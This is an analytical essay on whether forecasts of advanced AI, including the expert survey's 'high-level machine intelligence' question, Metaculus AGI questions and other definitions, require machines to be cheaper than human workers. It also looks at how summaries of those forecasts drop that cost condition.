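The HLMI definition is 43 words long and takes about ten seconds to read. The respondents are researchers, who are used to exact definitions, and in 2023 they received $50 for a survey that took an estimated median of 16 minutes, or almost $190 an hour. They also seem to have stayed engaged, since 95% of them finished and 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it.

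When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven worrying scenarios, no more than 22 of roughly 1,345 respondents chose "I don't understand" for any one scenario. However, someone who overlooks the words "and more cheaply" in a question doesn't know that they have misunderstood it.

The payment is weaker evidence that respondents read carefully than it seems, because everyone receives the same amount however closely they read. In a pilot with two groups of about 1,000 people, those offered $50 were much more likely to reply. The 2023 paper does not compare how carefully the two groups answered, and the team soon extended the offer to the unpaid group.

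Respondents also had little time. The 2,752 people who answered questions about the timing of AI milestones faced about six and a half each (17,793 in total), and each question required three numbers. Someone who spent all 16 minutes on these questions would have had about two and a half minutes for each, and the survey also covered the effects of AI. That is plenty of time to read a definition, but hardly enough to estimate when a robot will be able to repair a roof and how long it will then take to become cheaper than a roofer.

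Some answers show that people misread the questions. The team discarded 555 answers (3.1%) because the probabilities fell over time, such as a 30% chance of AI reaching a milestone within 10 years but only a 20% chance within 20. In 2022, 1.8% of answers had this problem. Some of these people may have thought they were dividing 100% among separate periods. Other respondents gave a calendar year, such as 2033, when the question asked for a number of years, and the team corrected those entries.

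These error rates are low, but the checks catch only answers that are impossible or in the wrong format, so they would miss a respondent who ignored cost but gave three consistent numbers.

### Reasons to think that they answer an easier question

A respondent may see the label "high-level machine intelligence", take it to mean something like AGI, and give the date they already had in mind for AGI. Survey methodologists call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of working through every part of the question.

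The survey makes it easy to answer without considering the cost condition. In another question, respondents say how much thought they have given to when "HLMI (or something similar)" will be developed, which suggests that the exact definition isn't important. Only 7.6% chose "a great deal". These people are the most likely to have a date ready, and may have arrived at it using a different definition. The others have to rely more on the survey's wording, but few of them will have a view on how quickly machines get cheaper.

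Two results from earlier sections fit this account. In 2023, the forecast dates for HLMI and for proving publishable theorems were close together, and researchers gave nearly identical dates in 2016 with the cost condition and in 2019 without it. We would expect both results if people were forecasting human-level AI in general.

They are also what we would expect from respondents who read the condition and decide that it makes no difference. Someone who thinks that the last tasks to be automated will need only software, and that this software will be cheap from the start, can take cost into account and still give the same date as someone who ignored it.

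Most respondents probably notice the cost condition, because the definition is short and the condition is in its main clause. It seems much less likely that many of them estimate when machines will be able to do the work and then add time for the cost to fall.

### What would a test need?

The more answers vary, the more people a split-ballot experiment needs, and these answers vary a great deal. In the original 2023 answers from Adamczewski, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the 15th and 85th percentiles were 7 and 50 years.

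These three numbers roughly fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve. In an exact lognormal distribution, the median would be as many times larger than the 15th percentile as the 85th percentile is larger than the median. Here the ratios are 2.9 and 2.5. The 15th and 85th percentiles of a bell curve are each 1.036 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithms is

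*σ* = (ln 50 − ln 7) / (2 × 1.036) ≈ 0.95

If the two versions of the question produce medians *m*₁ and *m*₂, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2*σ*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *m*₂ − ln *m*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The next table applies the formula to four possible effects.

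| Median without the cost condition | Median with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 22 years | about 1,560 |
| 20 years | 24 years | about 430 |
| 20 years | 26 years | about 205 |
| 20 years | 30 years | about 85 |

The price studies imply an effect of about two years for software that starts out a hundred times too expensive. Detecting an effect that small would take about 3,120 respondents, all answering in the same framing, and the whole 2023 wave had only 2,778. At that wave's response rate of 15%, AI Impacts would have to invite about 20,800 researchers, and paying each respondent $50 would cost $156,000.

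The 2023 AI Impacts survey had enough respondents to detect larger effects. In it, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, about half of them in the fixed-probabilities framing. Without inviting anyone else, AI Impacts could have split that half between two wordings, giving each group about 430 people, enough to detect a difference of four years.

A few enormous answers pull the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI up to 1,310 years, so the analysis would have to limit their influence. It could compare logarithms or use Yuen's test, which leaves out the most extreme answers at both ends. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to compare the 2022 and 2023 waves.

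If AI Impacts only deleted "and more cheaply" from the second version, some respondents would still imagine an affordable machine, because the question wouldn't specify the cost. A better version would ask when machines will do every task better than human workers "however much it costs".

If the two groups gave the same date, we still wouldn't know whether people had ignored the condition or thought it added nothing. It could help to give a third group a much stricter condition, such as machines doing every task better than people at a thousandth of the cost. A machine that costs as much as a worker would take three years to reach a thousandth of that cost if its cost fell tenfold a year, but 31 years if it fell by 20% a year, as a robot's might. Respondents who read the condition and have robots in mind should therefore give a much later date, and groups of one or two hundred would be large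 enough to show the difference. If the third group still gave the same date as the other two, the most likely explanation would be that people ignore the cost condition.

A memory check would cost less. After respondents had given their forecasts and could no longer see the definition, the survey would ask which of several listed conditions had applied. The list would include "cheaper than human workers" and a condition that was not in the definition, such as "faster than human workers", to show how many people were guessing. With 400 respondents, the share who chose "cheaper" would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The check would measure only memory, and some respondents may remember the condition without having used it.

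AI Impacts may hesitate to change a question that it has used since 2016. For consistency, it still asks about 40 years in the HLMI question instead of the usual 50, even though Grace and colleagues say the discrepancy began as a mistake. But an experiment wouldn't have to interrupt the series, because most respondents could still get the original wording.

### How the condition disappears from summaries

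Few people who cite the survey have seen the questionnaire. Most learn about HLMI from abstracts, reviews and news articles, many of which leave out the cost condition.

| Where the description appears | How it describes the milestone | Mentions cost |
|---|---|---|
| The HLMI question | "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes |
| AI Impacts, glossary | The same words | Yes |
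| Grace and colleagues, abstract | "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" | No |
| AI Impacts, overview of the surveys | AI reaching "human-level capabilities" | No |
| Adamczewski, suggested summary | "feasible to automate all tasks or occupations" | No |
| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, summary | "machines outperforming humans at every task" | No |
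| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, main text | "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | No |
| Vive USA | Machines surpassing humans at all possible tasks | No |
| Portfolio | Machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people | Yes |

The first omission is in the 2023 paper's own abstract. Grace and colleagues keep the word "unaided" and the assumption that science continues undisrupted, but drop the cost condition, the jury exception and the instruction about feasibility. A reader could reasonably conclude that a machine that did everything very well would count even if it cost a million dollars an hour to run. The full definition appears in the body of the paper.

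An appendix to the same paper contains a more revealing slip, expanding HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence" instead of "high-level machine intelligence". The team's overview of its surveys also refers to "human-level" capabilities. If the people who chose the definition sometimes think of it as human-level AI, respondents who saw it for ten seconds may well do the same.

Adamczewski leaves cost out of his suggested summary but prints both definitions in full later in the same report. He wants a short summary to convey both the uncertainty of the combined forecast and the disagreement among experts, but he doesn't list cost among the things it should include. Leaving cost out of a single sentence is defensible, particularly if the condition adds only a year or two, but people who see only that sentence can't know that he left it out.

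To see which of the survey's dates other researchers repeat, he also looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Eleven gave no numbers from the survey, one reported forecasts for two narrow tasks, and one reported only the risk of extinction. Of the other seven, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

Seven articles are a small sample. If they were a random draw from all the articles that report either date, the share giving only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. Adamczewski also didn't record whether the six articles that gave only HLMI kept the cost condition. His count does show that readers are more likely to see the HLMI date, so paraphrases of HLMI matter more than those of FAOL.

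### A review that uses another survey's definition

The most serious misstatement in the table is in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2026 for policymakers and other decision-makers. Its chapter on definitions explains HLMI in the words of Müller and Bostrom, who used the same label for their own milestone.

The error comes in the next chapter, where the review reports the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in the 2023 survey. It quotes Müller and Bostrom's wording as the HLMI question, but the respondents answered a different version. The quoted wording lacks the changes that Grace and colleagues made when they adapted it in 2016, including the addition of the cost condition.

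This confusion is easy to make because at least three surveys have defined the label differently (GovAI's survey of the American public is the third). The way RAND produced the review may also have contributed. Language models drafted most of the prose, and the four human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers list the conflation of distinct concepts among the faults they repeatedly had to correct. There is no evidence of whether a model or a person introduced this one.

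The review also wrongly says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey told respondents the opposite. A policymaker who accepted both descriptions would think that researchers expect capable machines in 2047 and their full use in 2116, and might plan for a transition of almost seventy years. The survey doesn't support such a plan, because both questions are about what machines could do.

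The review separates three stages in the arrival of AGI: a system with the capability exists, businesses put it to use, and society changes. Taken literally, the HLMI date belongs somewhere between the first stage and the second. A machine that did every task better than people, but at twice the price, would complete the first stage without meeting the HLMI definition. It would also have to be cheaper than people, but nobody would need to have put it to use.

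### What newspapers keep

The Spanish-language article from Vive USA follows the abstract closely, reporting an even chance that machines will surpass people at all possible tasks by 2047. It compares this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and improves itself too fast to control. The singularity has no obvious connection to what machines cost, so the comparison makes HLMI look even more like a measure of intelligence alone. The headline also announces the year in which AI will take control, but the article contradicts this.

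Portfolio, by contrast, tells its Hungarian readers that under the study's definition machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. The explanation takes only one sentence, so lack of space can't fully explain why others leave cost out. But a few lines later Portfolio gives the FAOL date as the year when every occupation can be automated, without repeating the condition, so readers could easily think that only the first date depends on cost.

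### Does the omission mislead anyone?

Suppose respondents did allow for cost, and they expect machines to become good enough at everything in 2045 and cheap enough in 2047. Someone who has read only the abstract will think they expect the ability itself in 2047. That date is two years too late for anyone worried about what a very capable machine might do in the hands of a rich government, because the government could afford the machine before it was cheaper than human workers.

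An economist estimating when machines will undercut human labour could make a larger mistake by counting the wait for cheap robots twice. The respondents had already included that wait in the 2047 date, but someone who read 2047 as the date for ability alone might add ten years for robots to become cheap and arrive at 2057.

If respondents ignored the cost condition, the abstract accurately describes what they forecast, though not what AI Impacts asked them, and the economist is right to add the ten years.

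## Do Metaculus questions on AGI include a cost condition?

Unlike surveys, forecasting platforms have to decide whether a milestone has been reached, so their questions need conditions that somebody can check.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people answer a question about a date by assigning probabilities to the possible dates, and the site publishes the community's median. The question resolves when an event meets its resolution criteria (the written rules for settling it). Forecasters earn points for having given the actual date a high probability.

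Neither of Metaculus's two main questions on AGI limits what the system may cost. A much smaller question does use ESPAI's phrase "better and more cheaply", and its date is earlier than theirs.

### The two main questions

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020 and had about 1,700 forecasters by October 2025. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) opened in August 2020 and has had slightly more. Both questions set four tests for the AI system.

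| | Weakly general AI system | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 90% on average on exam questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only the first answer |
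| Game or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |
| People who can do all this | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| A single unified system | Required | Required |
| Limit on cost | None | None |

In a Turing test, judges converse with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a Turing test contest for chatbots. Winograd schemas are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The SAT is an American college admissions exam.

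Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the general question as it stood in March 2026. The system has to pass a Turing test only once, if Metaculus considers the test well designed, and assemble only one car. The programming test appears in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on the play-money prediction market Manifold.

"Unified" means the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress during a game. Developers can't pass by bundling four specialised programs. HLMI is more lenient in this respect, because different machines may do different tasks.

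Some of the rules restrict how a system gets its results, but none limits how much money can be spent. The 100-hour limit on *Montezuma's Revenge* applies to practice, and a developer could spend any amount on computing to learn from those hours. The SAT test allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data but doesn't limit spending. The programming test rules out the expensive method of generating many answers and submitting the best, but a system could still work on its single answer for a week.

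The questions also don't set a minimum speed, except indirectly through the Turing test, where judges would soon identify a machine that took an hour over each reply. They don't specify how quickly the robot must build the car.

### How the criteria changed

The weaker question was originally presented as being about AGI itself. In the early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the author noted that AGI is hard to define precisely and that another question already covered parity with humans in an adversarial test. The author meant this one to be closer to established benchmarks and conceded that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar".

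The question's title was later changed to match that admission. A copy dated March 2023, credited to Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), refers to a "weakly general AI system" and no longer includes the author's note. The four tests and their thresholds were the same, so earlier forecasts quoted as dates for AGI were also predictions of when AI would pass these modest tests.

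The general question became easier in one respect. The Manifold copy requires at least 75% on every subject in the set of exam questions, as well as an average of 90%. The March 2026 version requires only the average, so a system can now offset a low score in one subject with higher scores in others. None of these changes added or removed a cost condition.

### A system that costs $1 million a run

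Imagine that a company builds one system that passes all eight tests, and that every attempt at a test costs it $1 million.

The weaker question would resolve. Its rules accept either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If somebody disputed the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would decide by majority vote whether the system passed, and its cost would be irrelevant. The resolution date would be the day the company first publicly described the system and its abilities.

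The general question would also resolve. Four demonstrations would cost about $4 million, and the criteria don't require the company to repeat them or offer the system for sale.

Under the "better and more cheaply" condition, HLMI would not have arrived if a machine cost $1 million to hold a two-hour conversation that a person paid $50 an hour could hold for $100. The machine would cost 10,000 times as much as the person. If its cost fell tenfold each year, it would take four years to match the person's.

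A machine can pass eight tests and still fall short of HLMI, either because it costs too much or because it can't do some work, such as running a hospital ward. The next table separates these two reasons.

| System | Weakly general | General | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the eight tests but fails at much other work, $1 million a run | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same abilities, at a tenth of a worker's cost | Yes | Yes | No |
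| Does every task better than people, $1 million a run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does every task better than people, at a tenth of a worker's cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only in the third row is cost alone responsible for the difference between Metaculus and ESPAI. In the first two rows the system falls short of HLMI whatever it costs, because the tests cover so little of what people do. (The table assumes in the last two rows that one unified system does all the work, as Metaculus requires.)

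Even without a cost condition, money can delay a resolution, because someone has to pay for the demonstration. A large AI company could easily pay $4 million to be able to claim that it had built the first general AI system. At $10 billion a run, the company might never carry out the tests, and the question would stay open unless Metaculus accepted other evidence. The criteria therefore allow any cost that a sponsor is willing to pay once, whereas HLMI requires machines to be cheap enough that an employer would save money by using them.

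### The question that copies the ESPAI wording

The Metaculus question *In what year will there will be High Level Machine Intelligence* includes a cost condition: it is about machines that can do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question comes from the community of the AI 2025 forecasting survey. In July 2026, the estimate was 11 April 2028.

That date comes from very few forecasters. In early 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* page showed an estimate of 25 January 2033 from four forecasters. A companion question, *How likely do you think it is that overall, the impact of HLMI will be extremely negative*, had three forecasters then and 29 by July 2026. If the date question grew at a similar rate, it now has a few dozen forecasters. The estimate moved almost five years earlier in about a year and a half, but with so few forecasters, a handful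 of new ones could have caused most of that change.

The HLMI date is also hard to reconcile with the date for the weakly general system, which was August 2028 as forecast in the same month. A machine that outdid people at every cognitive task could presumably chat with a judge, take a mathematics exam and play an old video game. Yet HLMI, which is the harder milestone and has a cost condition as well, has a date about four months earlier. The more likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions, although the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since HLMI requires neither a single unified system nor a public test.

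### Questions that put a price on something else

Other Metaculus questions include a cost, but not the cost of having AI do a person's work. *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040* (Haiku, 2025) limits how much developers can spend on training hardware. In November 2025, thirteen forecasters gave a 5% chance that an AGI would be trained within that limit before 2040.

A system can have a high training cost and a low running cost, or the reverse. A company might spend $10 billion training a system and then rent it out for $1 an hour, far below most wages. That system would satisfy the cost condition in HLMI but fail Haiku's. An amateur's AGI that ran on home computers and took a month over each answer might satisfy Haiku's condition but fail the one in HLMI.

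Haiku's question also shows how many decisions a cost limit requires. The fine print in *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040*, a copy of the question on another site, bars developers from using rented cloud computing. It allows them to modify their hardware and link several devices if the total cost stays under the limit. Unusual hardware such as quantum computers can qualify if it is commercially available, and staff costs don't count. The HLMI definition compares machines with workers across the whole economy and has no such rules.

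Two other questions concern robots. One, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*, is about a robot that learns from video and costs less than $20,000. In July 2026, its 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%, up from 50% among 82 forecasters the previous November. One reason forecasters list is that many robots already cost less than $20,000, so the ability to learn may be the harder part.

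If such a robot worked 2,000 hours a year for four years, its purchase price would come to $2.50 an hour. Computing, power and repairs would be extra, but if the robot could do a $50-an-hour job unaided, they could add more than $40 an hour and it would still be cheaper than a person. The long cost lags for robots in the earlier illustrations therefore seem less likely, at least for work that a mass-produced body can handle. This reasoning is less useful for surgery, where the body may need to be far more precise and reliable.

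Metaculus has a question on when a general purpose robotic manipulator will be available for under $1,000. In a December 2024 copy of the question, the median forecast was December 2031, with 32 forecasters. The price is in 2022 dollars, so inflation can't push a robot over the limit.

The closest thing on Metaculus to a forecast of the starting cost, *C*, is a question about how much an hour of an emulated person's time will cost if a whole human brain is ever emulated on a computer. In October 2024, the site showed an estimate of 18.7k, presumably in dollars, which is about 370 times a wage of $50 an hour. If the cost then fell tenfold a year, an emulated worker would cost the same as a human at that wage after about 2.6 years. If it fell by 20% a year, that would take about 26 years. But an emulation has to reproduce a brain in detail, which other kinds of AI don't, so the figure is a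 poor guide to what the first AGI will cost.

### Defining AI by what it does to the economy

A forecaster can also include a cost condition without naming a price. The Metaculus user nostramus asked whether AGI would come before or after a year of 25% growth in the world economy, and quoted a definition by the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra. She calls software transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming people used it everywhere "it would be economically profitable to use it". With the economy growing at 2–3% a year, that means growth of 20–30% a year, enough to double the economy within four years.

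The word "profitable" partly serves the same purpose as "more cheaply" in the definition of HLMI. The $1 million system would be profitable for very few jobs, so it could hardly speed up growth tenfold. Like HLMI, the definition depends on what would happen if people used the machines sensibly, not on whether they already do. But it doesn't require machines to be cheaper at every task. If AI did most of the economy's work cheaply but left people a few jobs that were expensive to automate, it could be transformative without being HLMI.

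Longterm Wiki's loose summary of Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI* (2023) describes AI that compresses decades of scientific and technological progress into years, and doesn't mention cost. In November 2025, the median forecast was November 2039, from 161 forecasters. They put half of their combined probability between June 2030 and January 2060, and almost 12% after 2100. By February 2026, according to the wiki, the median was May 2040.

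A third approach is to measure output without mentioning AI. One Metaculus question is when the world's real GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. If AI causes that growth, people will have to put it to work first. The median forecast in February 2026 was October 2059.

Forecasters on a related question expected real GDP to exceed its previous peak by 25% only about four years after AGI. But October 2059 is 27 years after the date Metaculus gave for general AI at about that time. The 25% and 30% thresholds are too close to explain the difference. The questions had 66 and 114 forecasters, and those who answered the first may expect a much faster transformation than those who answered the second. If the four-year figure is right, the cost lag can't be long, because those four years also have to include building the machines and persuading people to use them.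 If the 27-year figure is right, the lag could be long, or adoption could be slow.

### Why question writers leave cost out

The weaker question's author explains why he chose benchmarks but doesn't mention cost. His choice may have excluded cost anyway, because benchmarks normally report a score but not how much it cost to achieve.

The main practical difficulty is that outsiders seldom know what a result cost. Ord wanted to compare the cost of AI agents with that of human programmers, and asked METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete, for the data. METR replied that its headline results show the best performance anyone can get from a model, regardless of cost. Such a test may cost much more than a thrifty user would pay for nearly the same result, so the costs of two tests can differ because of how the testers ran the models.

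A company's own figures would be no easier to check, because the company could choose whether to include the costs of training and salaries. That choice could decide whether the machine was cheaper than a worker, so a forecaster with points at stake would have good reason to object. Forecasters could also dispute which worker and wage to use in the comparison.

*Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposals for forecasters, suggests asking how much the world will spend on training AI. Because no public figure exists, it leaves the answer to the best estimate of a "resolution council". Such a council could also judge whether machines had become cheaper than people, but forecasters would then have to predict the council's judgement as well as the technology. That is a drawback on Metaculus, which prefers explicit and rigorous questions.

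### Why they might include it

The case for a cost condition is that an expensive demonstration has very little effect on the economy. An employee who does 250 jobs a year at $400 each costs $100,000 a year. If an AI system cost $1 million per job, replacing that employee would cost $250 million a year. The general question could resolve even if no employer had a reason to buy the system.

Forecasters who want to know about jobs therefore learn less from the two main questions than the word "general" suggests. The survey behind the small HLMI question offers some support for separating AI capability from its economic effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close to the results. The same respondents expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but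 it reached $30.4 billion, almost twice as much.

A question could use a published price so that resolving it wouldn't depend on a company's private accounts. For example, it might resolve when a company has sold a general AI system to the public for six months at no more than $50 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. A panel would then only have to agree on how much work the system does for that price. A company could still sell at a loss to win customers, but it would have to sustain that loss for six months. Surveys can set cost conditions more freely because nobody has to resolve them, and the Forecasting Research Institute includes a limit on running costs in its definition of AGI.

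### Why the gap from 2042 is not a measure of cost

The next table shows the medians for the two main questions over the past year. The 2025 figures come from Metaculus and the March 2026 figure from Longterm Wiki's copy.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
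| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The forecast date for the general AI question hardly changed in a year, while the date for the weaker question moved 16 months later over 11 months. Perhaps forecasters came to doubt that anyone would run the weaker question's tests in the required form. They may instead have decided that AI was progressing more slowly, though that should have pushed back the general date as well. Neither explanation involves the price of the system.

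The latest Metaculus date for the general system is about ten years earlier than ESPAI's 50% year of 2042. The cost condition may not explain the whole difference, because the Metaculus tests cover only a tiny part of human work. The only physical job the general system has to do is build a model car, while HLMI includes every physical job. The Metaculus date is four years later for the harder set of tests than for the weaker one, although neither mentions cost, and requiring every task could easily add more.

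The forecasters also differ. ESPAI surveyed published AI researchers once, in December 2024, while Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and can update their forecasts. The latest Metaculus medians also reflect a year and a half of news since the survey, and the forecast date for HLMI once fell by 13 years in less time than that.

The small question with the ESPAI wording gives a reason to doubt that cost explains most of the ten-year gap. If it did, this question, which includes a cost condition, should have a later date than the two that don't, but its date is the earliest of the three. The restriction to cognitive tasks probably explains part of this, and the choice of forecasters may explain the rest.

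Metaculus could measure the effect of cost much better than these comparisons do. It could ask the same forecasters both the general question and a second version that has the same tests but adds a maximum published price. The second date could not be earlier than the first, and the gap between each forecaster's two dates would be an estimate of how long the price will take to fall to that maximum.

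## Which other forecasting definitions of advanced AI mention cost?

Some forecasters set a maximum price for the AI, some limit its cost to a multiple of a person's, and others limit how much computing power it may use. Definitions based on AI's economic results count cost indirectly, while OpenAI's definition of AGI leaves it out.

### Up to five times the human cost

The Forecasting Research Institute included a cost limit in the definition of AGI it used in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public. In the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical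 tasks. The system must also have an "inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model, so it excludes the cost of training. For the $400 job in the earlier example, the limit is $2,000, so the $900 machine that fails the HLMI test would pass this one.

The looser limit makes only a small difference for software. If a machine's cost falls tenfold a year, it drops from five times a worker's cost to the same cost in about eight months, and if it falls fivefold a year, the drop takes a year. A robot that got 20% cheaper each year would need about seven years, but LEAP's definition leaves out physical work.

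LEAP's cost limit also avoids a problem with HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. If competition pushed wages down to what the machines cost, machines might never meet that condition. A machine that costs the same as a person is well within LEAP's limit.

The panel forecast whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. This is an indirect forecast of when AGI will arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement. If the panelists do agree, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

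The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive at some point, so it is not a 50% year in the sense used for HLMI. With an 80% chance that AGI ever arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057 if the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 are joined by a straight line. This is a rough estimate, because medians of separate answers can't strictly be multiplied.

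That is 15 years later than ESPAI's 2042, although LEAP's milestone is easier in that it allows a higher cost, excludes physical work and lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks. But the system must also beat very good professionals, be on sale and convince most of the panel. The two surveys also asked different people, so the gap does not show how cost affects the forecasts.

A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the milestone as a commercial system outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Like the abstract of the 2023 ESPAI paper, the footnote doesn't mention cost, but it sets a higher standard for human performance.

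FutureSearch, a forecasting group, uses a stricter condition in its tracker of AGI forecasts. A commenter on mckennameyer's forum post *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* quotes the tracker's definition: most purely cognitive labour can be automated "at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". This is close to HLMI, but it adds speed and leaves out physical work. The tracker's author concedes that it is "a bit of a stretch" to attribute this definition to some of the researchers listed, and included everyone who seemed close enough. Some of the dates may therefore come from people who did not consider cost.

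### Definitions that leave cost out

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "economically valuable" restrict which work counts but don't limit what the machine may cost. The $900 machine outperforms the $400 worker in the ordinary sense that its work is better. An economist might object that the worker, who costs less than half as much, performs better for the money. The definition allows that reading but doesn't require it.

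The charter also doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", or whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones. It gives no date and describes the timeline to AGI as uncertain. It has influenced forecasting through other people's use of its wording. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, adopts a similar definition that also omits cost, but it requires only work "at or above human level", so matching humans is enough.

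METR quotes a 1997 definition, written in the context of international security, that hints at practicality. It describes AI systems that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. A factory could hardly use a machine that cost a hundred times as much as its workers, though an army might if the machine decided a battle.

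### From a share of computing power to a price

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over programming at the companies that develop AI. Its definitions limit cost indirectly, by limiting how much of a company's computing power the AI may use, but they contain no prices.

The first of these milestones was the "superhuman coder" in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which was written for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress. To reach it, a company must be able to use 5% of its compute budget to run "30x as many agents as they have human research engineers", with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

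We can turn this into a price using a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion a year on computing and employs 1,000 engineers at $1 million each.

1. Five per cent of the compute budget is $500 million.
2. That money has to run 30,000 agents, so each may cost at most about $16,700 a year.
3. Each agent does 30 years of the best engineer's work in one year, so a year of such work may cost at most about $560.

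The AI must therefore be about 1,800 times cheaper than an engineer. In general, if *K* is the yearly compute budget and *E* the number of engineers, the limit is

cost of one engineer-year of work = 0.05*K* / (30*E* × 30) = *K* / (18,000*E*)

This calculation counts one agent working at 30 times the ordinary speed as 30 ordinary agents. Lifland and Jurkovic give speed more weight, presumably because some steps of a project can't start until others are finished, so adding workers helps less than speeding them up. They assume that a 30-fold increase in speed is equivalent to having 900 (30²) times as many workers. Combined with the 30-fold increase in numbers, that makes the superhuman coder equivalent to a 27,000-fold increase in engineers.

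The 5% refers to computing power, not wages. It is roughly the share that Lifland and Jurkovic expected companies to be using for automated research by the time they had a superhuman coder.

They also estimated how long the final improvement in cost and speed would take. Their preceding milestones require AI to do the work "at the same cost and speed as humans", so this estimate starts from parity with humans. Measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate, Lifland's median was 6.9 and Jurkovic's was 6, while forecasters from FutureSearch gave 13.5. Lifland's 80% interval runs from one month to four years. He later found a mistake in his reasoning and calculated that he should have arrived at 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on which price data he used.

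Those estimates don't cover the cost lag, which ends when AI work costs the same as human work. But Jurkovic guessed that the first systems with the necessary skills would probably have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before an hour of their work cost less than an engineer's. If their cost fell tenfold a year, that would take one to two years. He also thought developers might never let running costs rise far above human ones, in which case there would be no lag.

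### A cost rule that somebody could check

*Timelines Forecast* also contains an unusually exact cost condition, taken from the AI 2025 survey. It applies to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has tested both people and AI systems. The computing power an AI system uses on a task may cost no more than a person's wages for doing the task equally well.

The rule comes with a method for calculating the human cost of a test on which the AI gets some questions wrong. Suppose a test has ten questions, and paying people to solve them would cost $100 for the cheapest, $200 for the next, and so on up to $1,000. If the AI solves six questions, the method adds up the costs of the six cheapest, which total $2,100, and then adds $600, the highest of those six costs, for each of the four unsolved questions. The AI may therefore spend $4,500 on the whole test.

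Such a rule works because the test has a fixed list of tasks with known human costs. To apply it to HLMI, somebody would have to estimate the human cost of every task in the economy. Even on RE-Bench, applying the rule requires the testers to disclose how much computing power the AI used.

### The automated coder

The headline forecast in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is for a new milestone, an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff. To qualify, it must be as productive in a present-day company as the human coders would be without AI, while using 5% of the company's computing power.

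The new definition keeps the share of computing power but drops the 30-fold increases in numbers and speed. The same 5% now has to do the work of only *E* engineers, so the limit is

cost of one engineer-year of work = 0.05*K* / *E* = *K* / (20*E*)

The next table applies both formulas to the imaginary company with 1,000 engineers and to one with as many engineers but ten times the spending on computing.

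| Cost of one engineer-year of work | Compute budget of $10 billion | Compute budget of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, at most | $560 | $5,600 |
| Automated coder, at most | $500,000 | $5 million |
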